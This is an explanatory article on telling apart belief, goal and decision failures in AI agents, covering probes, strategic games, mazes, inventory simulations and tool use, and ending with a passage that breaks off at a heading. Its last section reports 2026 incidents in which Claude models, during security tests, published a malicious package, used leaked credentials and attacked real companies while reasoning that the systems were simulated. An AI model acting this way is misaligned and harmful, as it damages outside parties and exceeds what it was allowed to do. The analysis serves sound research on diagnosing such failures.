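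Because the calculation uses the stated payoffs, it cannot distinguish a decision failure from an unintended goal. The prompt also listed the opponent's points, and a model that cared about both players' scores would sometimes pass up points of its own. Another finding is harder to explain as an unintended goal. Llama often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but the probability it gave action B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. The preference for A persisted when B was listed first, so the model was favouring the letter rather than the first option. This looks much more like a fault in how the model chooses than a goal, though a preference for a letter could formally count as one.

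The researchers also edited the models' beliefs by adding a scaled version of the probe's weights to the activations. They then checked whether play moved closer to how the model behaves when the edited belief is true. In matrix games it did in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Results were close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B in poker, and also in The Chameleon, where the edit relied on the weaker method for reading the secret word. The matrix result is some evidence that the decoded belief affects play, but the effect is unreliable.

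Stronger models have less of this problem in simple games. The researchers could not probe GPT-5.4 mini, so they relied on the beliefs it reported. Choosing the best response to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of trials with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of trials with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly showed no preference for particular letters.

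### Knowing and doing in other tasks

The knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues reported in April 2025 appeared in a game where the player chooses among buttons with unknown payoffs. They asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write out a standard algorithm for the game, which scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely pressed buttons. The model then had to calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one.

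The calculations were usually correct, but only 21 percent of the presses that followed a correct calculation were optimal, while 58 percent were greedy. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives the greedy share as 64 percent.

The model had just written the correct scores, so a lack of information is an unlikely explanation. A short-sighted goal is still possible, because the greedy button is a good choice for a player who cares only about the next payoff. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it came close to the algorithm's results. It could therefore choose well among buttons it knew, and its main weakness was not trying new ones enough. Reward-based training increased exploration, but the researchers trained only the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

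Later work looked for the same gap in tool use. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked each model every question ten times without tools and classified a tool as necessary if any answer was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator or a search engine. The four small Qwen3 and Llama models made the wrong choice about whether to use the tool on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions.

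Linear probes could often predict from the model's activations whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call it. But in the late layers, just before the model responded, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. Most mistakes arose between recognizing the need and making the call.

Some of these mistakes may not be failures. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of arithmetic problems and failed to call it when necessary on only 3.5 percent. If extra calls have no downside, making them is a sensible precaution. The probe may also detect that a question is hard, which does not show that the model treats difficulty as a reason to use a tool.

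*From Knowing to Acting* found that the version of Qwen3 that reasons first acted wrongly on a correct judgement hardly more often than it acted correctly on a wrong one. Both kinds of mismatch may have become rare, or both may still be common and occur about equally often.

### Noticing a problem and paying too much to fix it

More capable models can still have trouble acting on what they notice in a long task. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put models in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, including port congestion, supplier trouble and changes in demand, affected the costs. Each week the model saw noisy signs of these conditions, placed an order and wrote its reasons. Another language model checked which problems those reasons mentioned.

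The researchers compared each model with two computer policies. One kept stock at a fixed level and ignored the signs. The other used the same signs as the model to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, then tested possible orders on about 200 simulated futures. The skill score is

(cost of the fixed rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the fixed rule − cost of the informed policy).

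In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the informed policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a score of 562 / 2,169, or about 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected most problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that used none of the warning signs. The models sometimes ordered too little and sometimes too much. During one period of port congestion, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the problem but stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units on the way. The congestion held up those units, and the model ran out of stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering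 80 more units, although it needed only about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit.

In runs where congestion overlapped with rising demand, models still had shortages in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks when they correctly named a problem. That share is a poor measure of decision failures. Every model had more shortages in weeks when it named a problem than in weeks when it missed one, because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to manage. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

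Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mainly in control rather than in estimating the hidden state. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a model can name a problem correctly and still have a false belief about how the environment works, such as how long the problem will last. Claude Sonnet 5 may have overestimated how quickly the port would clear, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have overestimated how long the canal would stay closed. The informed policy had the exact probabilities that each problem would continue, while the models had only a description in words. Asking the models how long they expected each problem to last would help show whether the failures came from control or from false beliefs.

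### An unused belief or no belief at all

If a probe of the courier's activations indicates that the addressee is in the east, but the courier goes west, the courier may have failed to act on its belief. Or its choice may depend on a different part of the network, which represents the addressee as being in the west. In that case, the wrong turn is a belief failure, and the probe did not decode the courier's belief.

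*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* argues that the two accounts largely coincide. It defines an internal belief as an estimate that a linear probe can read from the activations that feed into the choice of action. The parts of the network that use those activations also begin with a linear calculation, so they could read the estimate too. If the model ignores an accurate estimate and acts on some other representation, the paper counts this as one way of failing to turn beliefs into actions.

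This is a good argument that the model could have done better with the information it had, but it doesn't show that the model had computed the opponent's strategy. For Llama in the matrix games, a simple linear predictor that used only the payoffs and past moves estimated that strategy almost as well as the probe did. So the probe could have combined the model's memory of individual moves into an estimate that the model never made. The same predictor did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model seems to have computed something about those.

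Another result suggests that the models can act without the decoded belief. In some matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers varied how much reasoning it took to tell them apart. In the version where probes were worst at identifying the type, Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time and Qwen3 86 percent. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs. However, the versions differed in how much information they gave the models as well as in difficulty.

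The two accounts call for different repairs. A model that relies on a poorer estimate needs a way to bring the better one into its decision, but better access may not be enough for a model that already uses a good estimate and is biased towards the letter A. Researchers can test whether better access helps by writing the decoded belief into the prompt. In the three kinds of game, this changed the models' choices considerably and weakened Llama's preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. Part of the problem therefore seems to be how these models use a belief, even when it is stated in the prompt.

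## What an imprecise reading of beliefs does to the verdict

The recovery rate and the belief-action gap both depend on an estimate of what the agent believed. If the estimate is wrong, researchers can blame a false belief that the agent never had, or miss one that it did have. The effect on the verdict depends on the size of the error, how close the agent's options were in value, and how often a wrong estimate would make a mistake look justified by chance.

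### Three couriers with the same reading

Suppose the addressee is in the east, three couriers go west, and a probe reads each courier as giving "west" a probability of 0.6. The first courier does hold that belief. The second is almost certain of "west", but the probe's readings are biased towards 0.5. The third is almost certain of "east", and the probe has misread it.

| | Courier's probability on "west" | Probe's reading | West / east by the courier's belief | West / east by the reading |
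|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague belief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Sharp false belief | 0.95 | 0.6 | 9.5 / 0.5 | 6 / 4 |
| True belief, misread | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 / 9.5 | 6 / 4 |

Researchers who relied on the reading would classify all three wrong turns as belief failures. They would be right about the first two couriers, but the third has a goal failure or a decision failure. If the couriers could also have read the notice board, researchers would misjudge the second courier too. At a confidence of 0.6, reading the board is worth 9 and going west only 6, so the second courier would appear to have wrongly skipped the board. At its real confidence of 0.95, going west without reading the board was the better choice.

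Researchers usually train a probe on the true state of the environment because they have no record of what the agent believed. During training, they therefore count any difference between the probe's output and the true state as the probe's error, even if the agent was wrong and the probe read its belief correctly. When they apply the probe to a failed run, they count the same kind of difference as a false belief held by the agent. They can't determine from the true state alone which interpretation is right.

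A powerful probe can also hide a false belief. If the activations accurately encode the evidence, the probe may learn to infer the right answer from it even when the agent drew the wrong conclusion. The decoded belief would then be true, and researchers would look for a fault in the agent's goal or decision-making rather than in its beliefs.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes the same problem in probes that classify statements as true or false. The statement "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have been trained on text about Bissau, so the label "false" may not match anything the model has learned. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model is uncertain or the probe can't classify the statement.

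Their own probe has a third label, "neither", for statements such as those about invented cities. It can also return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A set with several labels signals uncertainty. This makes a vague reading easier to recognize. But the right label here is the one that people assigned, so even a confident reading may not match the model's belief.

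The choice of training examples can cause a different confusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes trained only in contexts where the model answers truthfully. The correct answer and the model's answer are always the same in those contexts, so the probe could learn to read either. A courier probe trained only on successful deliveries has the same flaw. It might learn which door the courier is about to take. It would then return the wrong door on every failed run, making the mistake look like a belief failure. Adding wrong turns to the training data would separate the addressee's location from the courier's choice, but not from the courier's belief.

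### How much error a verdict can survive

For two actions a and a′, let A(s) = U(a, s) − U(a′, s) be the advantage of the first in state s. Let b be the agent's belief and b̂ the probe's reading of it. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ · Σ |b(s) − b̂(s)|,

which is the amount of probability that someone would have to move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability changes the expected advantage most when it goes from the state with the lowest advantage to the state with the highest. The error in the expected advantage is therefore at most

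TV · (max A − min A).

For the courier, the advantage of going west over going east is 10 if the addressee is in the west and −10 otherwise, a range of 20. Suppose its belief in "west" is 0.55 and the probe reads 0.45. The distance is 0.1, so the expected advantage can shift by up to 2 points. Here it shifts by the full 2, from 1 to −1, which reverses the verdict. A courier that went west because of its actual belief now seems to have a goal failure or a decision failure.

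A comparison between two actions is safe if the error is smaller than the absolute value of the expected advantage under the reading, divided by the range.

| Comparison | Reading | Expected advantage of the first option | Range | Safe if the error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West or east | 0.55 on "west" | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| West or east | 0.8 on "west" | 6 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Notice board or west | 0.8 on "west" | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
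| Open the likelier door or listen, with one move left (tiger problem) | 0.95 on that door being safe | 5.5 | 110 | 0.05 |

The same reading of 0.8 can firmly support one verdict and barely support another. With more than two actions, the verdict is only as reliable as the least reliable comparison between the best action and an alternative.

Applying the bound requires knowing the distance between the reading and the agent's belief. Researchers can usually measure only the distance between the reading and the truth, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* does for its estimates of an opponent's strategy. Even a perfect reading would score poorly on that measure if the agent's belief were badly mistaken.

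Like a model's reports, a probe's readings can rank cases well and still give the wrong probabilities. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe trained on plain statements to statements in a chat format. The probe ranked true statements above false ones 92 percent of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99 percent of the time in Qwen3 8B, but the offset of its scores changed. Lowering every score by 0.4 in log odds would turn a probability of 0.55 into 0.45 without changing the ranking.

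Models' answers can have a similar offset. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares what probes recover with what models answer, and attributes most of the gap to a misplaced threshold between "yes" and "no" that is already visible in the models' output scores. When a probe and an answer disagree, the cause may therefore be this threshold rather than hidden knowledge.

In a maze, the bound is often uninformative. Each state is a whole map, so if the model assigns probability 1 to one map and the probe decodes another, the distance is 1 even if the maps differ by a single wall. Even a probe that labelled each cell correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect 11 × 11 map only about 30 percent of the time. Many of these errors would not affect the best move, so researchers need to find out which ones do.

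### When a partial reading is enough

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give a condition under which partial information can support a diagnosis. They ask a model factual questions about a situation and, separately, which action to take. If the model gets the facts right but the action wrong, its decision-making is at fault only if a single action is right in all situations with the same factual answers.

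Checking pairs of situations is not enough. Suppose the right moves are left or up in one situation, up or right in a second, and left or right in a third. Every pair shares a right move, but no move is right in all three.

A similar rule works for a probe that narrows the state down to a few possibilities. If the agent's move is best in all of them, it is optimal under any belief confined to those states. If the same alternative is better in all of them, no such belief can justify the move. In any other case, researchers should withhold a verdict or use the probabilities. Leaving both shafts open in the flooded mine is one such case. It is never the best action given the facts, but neither way of blocking a shaft is better in both states.

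Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems, which score a list of possible actions without writing out reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which does reason. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly. By itself, this suggests that decision failures are very common.

The condition weakens that conclusion for the more realistic tasks. Giving the systems the correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points for all but two of them. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, telling one system its next subgoal added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. The systems often lacked something that the questions did not cover.

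Better evidence comes from situations that the researchers generated so that the facts determined the right action. Some models read every fact correctly and chose perfectly when given a list of the facts, but scored 20 to 45 points lower when they had to both read the facts and choose the action from the history. When a short program combined these models' own factual answers, it reached the right action at least 96 percent of the time.

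### Planning on one state, several states or all of them

Suppose a building has one room in its west wing and two in its east wing. A probe gives probabilities of 0.4 for the western room and 0.3 for each of the others. The courier can try every room in the wing it chooses, and a successful delivery earns 10 points. A directory at the entrance lists the right room, and reading it deducts 1 point.

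| What the researcher plans on | Choices that count as optimal |
|---|---|
| The likeliest room | West |
| Any of the two likeliest rooms | West or east |
| The whole distribution, if there is no directory | East |
| The whole distribution, if there is a directory | Read the directory |

Going west is worth 4, going east 6 and reading the directory 9. Planning for only the most likely room gives the wrong answer because it ignores the combined probability of the two eastern rooms. Accepting any choice that is best for at least one candidate room allows going west or east but never reading the directory, since that loses a point whenever the room is known. This method can therefore accept a choice that is suboptimal under the full distribution and reject the optimal one.

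The "any of k" score can only rise with k. Let Opt(s) be the set of best moves in state s. The moves that count as optimal are

Opt(s₁) ∪ Opt(s₂) ∪ … ∪ Opt(s_k),

and another candidate can add moves to this set but never remove any. If each candidate independently made a random move optimal 45 percent of the time, the move would pass 83 percent of the time with three candidates, 95 percent with five and over 99 percent with ten. Real candidates tend to be close together, so the increase would be slower.

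Arghal and colleagues would need to show that longer lists raise the model's score more than they raise the score of random moves under the same rule before treating the better fit as evidence of planning under uncertainty.

Planning on the whole distribution is the right method in principle, but it requires a probability for each complete state. The maze probe gives separate probabilities for each cell, and multiplying them would assign probability to impossible grids with two agents or no goal. The belief-action gap experiments mostly avoided this problem by combining their probes into a single distribution over complete states.

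The probabilities also have to be on the right scale. Arghal and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer labels in the training data until every label was as common as the most frequent one. The probe is therefore trained as if goals were as common as open floor. In a grid with 100 open cells and one goal, this could inflate the odds of "goal" against "open" by a factor of 100. Some of the blur around the goal in the decoded maps may come from these repeated examples.

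A second set of probes, each trained on a single grid size, supports this suspicion. A larger share of the cells they labelled as the agent or goal were correct, but on the three largest sizes they missed the true positions much more often. The model was the same in both cases, so how vague its "belief" looks depends partly on the probe.

### How often chance would excuse a mistake

A wrong move can fit a decoded map by luck. In an open room with m × m floor cells, moving up lies on a shortest path if the goal is in a higher row than the agent. If both are in random cells, they share a row with probability 1/(m + 1), and otherwise the goal is equally likely to be above or below. The chance that moving up is optimal is therefore

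m / (2(m + 1)).

A planner using a meaningless map would accept 42 percent of all moves on the 5 × 5 floor of a size-7 grid and 46 percent on the 13 × 13 floor of a size-15 grid.

Random positions make an unfair comparison, however, because the probe's errors are usually small. If the goal is five cells up and five to the right, shifting it by one cell can't make "left" a good move. A fairer baseline would use errors of the probe's own size that have nothing to do with what the model believed:

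1. Record the probe's errors on each grid, including how far it misplaced the agent and the goal and which walls it missed or invented.
2. Apply the errors from one grid to another grid of the same size and density, discarding impossible results.
3. Count how many of the model's real mistakes are optimal on the altered map.
4. Repeat this with errors from many grids and take the average.

If the decoded maps recover no more mistakes than these borrowed errors do, the recovery rate is not evidence of false beliefs. Researchers would need a separate baseline for each density. In a corridor with two exits, an agent can only make a mistake by walking into a wall or going the wrong way, and any map error that places the goal behind the agent will make the wrong way look right.

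Arghal and colleagues report no chance baseline for their recovery rate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares the models' payoffs with those of random play, but that comparison doesn't show how often an unrelated belief would justify the same choices.

Another useful comparison is the true grid with its inner walls removed. If a model headed towards the goal and ignored obstacles, its mistakes would be optimal on this empty map, which researchers can draw without looking at any activations. Simple baselines sometimes do better than probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a test in which two kinds of probe scored below a rule based on length in all 20 runs.

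### Correcting the recovery rate

Let x be the share of mistakes that really were optimal under the model's belief. Let s be the share of those mistakes that the test recovers, and c the share of all other mistakes that it recovers by accident. The observed recovery rate is then

r = s · x + c · (1 − x), so x = (r − c) / (s − c).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The average recovery rate in the maze study was 0.579. If s were 0.9 and c were 0.25, the share of belief failures would be 0.329 / 0.65, or about 0.51. If c were 0.45 instead, the share would be 0.129 / 0.45, or about 0.29.

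| Estimated share of belief failures | s = 0.9 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| c = 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

These values of s and c are only illustrative, but they show that the same observed rate could mean that belief failures made up under a third of the mistakes or nearly three quarters of them.

An estimate below 0 or above 1 means the assumed values can't be right. In the densest mazes, for example, the recovery rate was 0.374, so c can't be 0.45 there if s is 0.9. The formula also treats all belief failures alike, although a probe may detect a misplaced goal more easily than a missing wall.

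Researchers could measure c by creating mistakes with a known cause. They could tell the model to walk to a particular corner, confirm that it understands the grid, and then judge its moves by the original goal. Any move the test recovers would be a goal failure misclassified as a belief failure. Measuring s is harder because it requires false beliefs that researchers already know about.

### What the probe contributes

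Part of the decoded belief may come from the probe's own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

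| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorizing. The main maze probe has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and Arghal and colleagues report no control task for it. The probe's size makes that check worthwhile, though it doesn't prove that the probe memorized anything.

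Random labels for words make little sense in a maze, so the control has to suit the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a useful example. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

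For a maze probe, researchers could shuffle the labels for each coordinate among grids of the same size. The shuffled data would preserve general patterns, such as the outer wall, which takes up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid. Any higher accuracy on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would have to come from information about the particular grid.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews other baselines and a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. One baseline is to train probes on networks with random weights, and even these networks turn out to contain a good deal of decodable information. On probe power, some researchers argue for the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. But diagnosing a mistake requires knowing what the model had computed, and a powerful probe may compute things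 the model had not. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses linear probes for this reason, and reports that non-linear ones supported its conclusions.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property from the models' activations anyway.

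### When and where to take the reading

Reading the map before the model reasons can mislead researchers in either direction. If the model detects a wall only while reasoning but still makes the wrong move, the early map can make this look like a belief failure. If the map starts out accurate but becomes wrong during reasoning, the early reading will make a belief failure look like a fault in the model's goal or decision. A later reading avoids these errors but, in the maze study, recovers less of the map.

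Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the number of steps to the goal. Although some other information became harder to read after reasoning, the non-linear probe's average error on this estimate fell from 3.16 steps to 2.67. This is still too imprecise to identify the best move. In a maze without loops, a step in the right direction shortens the route by one and a step in the wrong direction lengthens it by one, so the remaining distances differ by only two steps.

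The choice of layer matters too. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on truthful contexts read the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model was deceptive, but gave the opposite answer in later layers. Arghal and colleagues used the middle layer of the three they tested, where the maps were most accurate. Choosing the layer where the truth is easiest to read is sensible for finding information about the grid, but it will miss a false belief that forms in a later layer.

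Researchers can also test a probe by taking a reading at a point where the model can't yet have the belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probes gave confident verdicts on words such as "the" and "city", before there was enough of the statement to be true or false. If a maze probe locates the goal with high confidence before the prompt has reached that part of the grid, it must be relying on where goals usually are.

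### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. The researchers start with true beliefs because these help explain a model's success, and leave systematically false ones for later, but diagnosing a failure requires the false ones. Accuracy can also mislead because other properties coincide with truth in a test set. When the researchers added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to a set of common facts, the accuracy of an existing type of probe fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

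Beliefs are coherent if they fit together and stay the same when the question is rephrased. A decoded map with a dozen goals is incoherent if the model has learned that there is only one. Researchers could test a maze probe by rotating the grid and checking whether the decoded map rotates with it. But coherence is not enough, because a probe that tracks "most people in the West believe this" can be as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

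Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A single maze probe that handles every grid size meets a weak version of this requirement. A stronger test would apply the same probe to a grid described in sentences, or to a map of a building.

Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to do. Researchers can test this by editing the representation, though the maze study's edits at single layers had no effect. The test also requires some knowledge of the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them, but the two will behave differently.

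*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* relies mainly on accuracy, arguing that a game has definite hidden facts and that knowing them is enough to choose well. The paper also tests coherence over time by comparing changes in the decoded beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule requires. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by turn 3 of the other two games. In Llama's matrix games, the decoded beliefs also began to change too little in response to new evidence. The models may have become worse at updating, but a probe would produce a similar decline if its readings became noisier and drifted towards the middle.

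### Testing the probe on known false beliefs

The most direct way to tell a false belief from a bad reading is to plant a false belief and check whether the probe detects it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) does this with facts about the world, using prompts or extra training on invented documents. Standard truth probes usually classified the planted falsehoods as true and the real facts they replaced as false, as accurate probes should if the model had come to believe the falsehoods.

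A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false. So one probe can indicate that a model believes a statement while another detects signs that the statement is false, and neither result alone is enough to tell what the model will act on.

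Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that researchers can't assume a prompt meant to plant a belief has done so. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it held to that identity so firmly that they think its belief had changed. With more theatrical prompts, it almost always dropped the role when told to stop. Similarly, a prompt that misdescribes a maze could change the model's belief about the maze or just get it to pretend.

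Some beliefs may also be too indefinite for a probe to read correctly. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home but may have no particular belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A model might similarly represent the goal as "up and to the right" without representing its exact cell. A probe that has to choose a cell would then attribute to the model a precise error it never made.

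In a maze study, the following checks would strengthen a verdict:

1. Plant false beliefs about walls and goals, and confirm them by watching whether the model takes the detours they imply. The share of the resulting mistakes that the test recovers is an estimate of s. Beliefs planted by a prompt may be easier to read than ones the model formed by misreading a grid, so this estimate may be too high.
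2. Choose the probe, layer, moment and planning method on separate grids before examining any mistakes. Otherwise, researchers could keep adjusting them until the recovery rate looked impressive.
3. Repeat the analysis with a smaller probe and at another moment, and report how many verdicts change.
4. Give no verdict when the likely error in the reading is large enough to reverse it, and report how often this happens.
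5. After a mistake that looks like a belief failure, rerun the decision with one added sentence that corrects the suspected error, such as a missing wall. As a control, add an equally long true sentence about an irrelevant wall. If only the relevant correction changes the move, the diagnosis has support that doesn't depend on the probe.

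## When the goal may have shaped the belief: Claude's security-test incidents of 2026

An agent's goal can influence what it believes. If the agent interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, it may act optimally on a false belief that its goal helped produce. Anthropic faced this problem in practice in 2026, when it tried to explain why its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

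### Four intrusions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, breaking into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment gave it access. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

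- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It went looking for the target, concluded that the internet it had found was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped after recognizing the name of a real company.
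- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then entered an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise. It tried to give up seven more times.

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

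### Two diagnoses

Anthropic reported the first three incidents on July 30, before it had discovered the one involving Opus 4.6. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. According to Anthropic, the false statement about internet access had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic therefore mostly diagnosed a failure of belief, which it blamed on the test set-up. But it also thought that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that were less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

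A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

On September 9, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It also said it was no longer confident about what Claude had believed, because its earlier assessment had relied only on what Claude said it believed.

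### The same evidence without its context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize the signs of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result the model had received, by itself, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment in only three places, or about 1 percent of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72 percent of its actions and didn't address the question in the other 27 percent.

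The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers asked the separate instances about the evidence, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But the actions where it took no position explain little of the gap, because it called the evidence real in only about 1.5 percent of the actions where it did take one.

The missing context matters more. Only the original model had the whole history, including the assurance that there was no internet access. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that everything it can reach is simulated, then finds a clue that is four times as likely to come from a real system. An observer who started with even odds would put the probability that the system is real at 80 percent, while the model would put it at 0.4 percent, and both would have reasoned correctly. After five independent clues of this strength, however, the model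 should rate the two possibilities about equally likely, and after ten it should be almost certain that the systems are real.

Mythos 5 saw far more than ten clues, but they may not have been independent. A very elaborate simulation would have realistic certificates, websites and error messages all at once, so none of these would be strong evidence against it. In July, Anthropic pointed out that security exercises often include realistic details.

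The research model allows a fairer comparison because it spent part of its run explicitly considering whether the internet was real. Separate instances classified 66 percent of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while the original model classified 31 percent that way in its reasoning.

The beliefs Mythos 5 reported also changed in a suspicious direction. The accumulating evidence should have made a fair reader more worried about affecting real systems, but the model became less likely to acknowledge that possibility. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers saying they might peaked at about 88 percent shortly after the model decided to publish the package, had dropped to about 15 percent by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package, around action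 1,400.

Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so could the model's reading of its own earlier text. Each time Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, it added a statement to its history that later answers could repeat. The software condensed that history twice during the run, and after the second time the share of worried answers jumped back to about 40 percent. The wording of the history may therefore have strongly influenced the answers.

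### Making the evidence clearer

Anthropic next edited the transcript to see whether better evidence would have stopped the model. In one test, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45 percent of reruns, the same as before.

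This is weaker evidence than it seems that the belief made no difference, because the model may have mentioned the possibility of real effects more often without thinking it much more likely. When the researchers asked the model at the end of reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging this possibility rose only from 10 to 17 percent, with overlapping margins of error.

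A single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. With that line present, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The other models responded to different information.

| Model | What it said about the outside systems | What stopped it in reruns |
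|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An outright statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the user prohibiting access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. With a fictitious company name it never backed off, so its belief about the target did affect its behaviour.

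Opus 4.7's important false belief was about permission. It answered that it had authorization 75 percent of the time. It also answered that the company was real 89 percent of the time, so asking only about that would have led to a wrong diagnosis of a goal failure or a decision failure. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate of action against the company from about 69 to 23 percent, while a record showing that the company was an established business made no difference. The belief about permission was fragile, since the model always conceded that it had none when the researchers asked who had granted it.

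### Acting on a small probability

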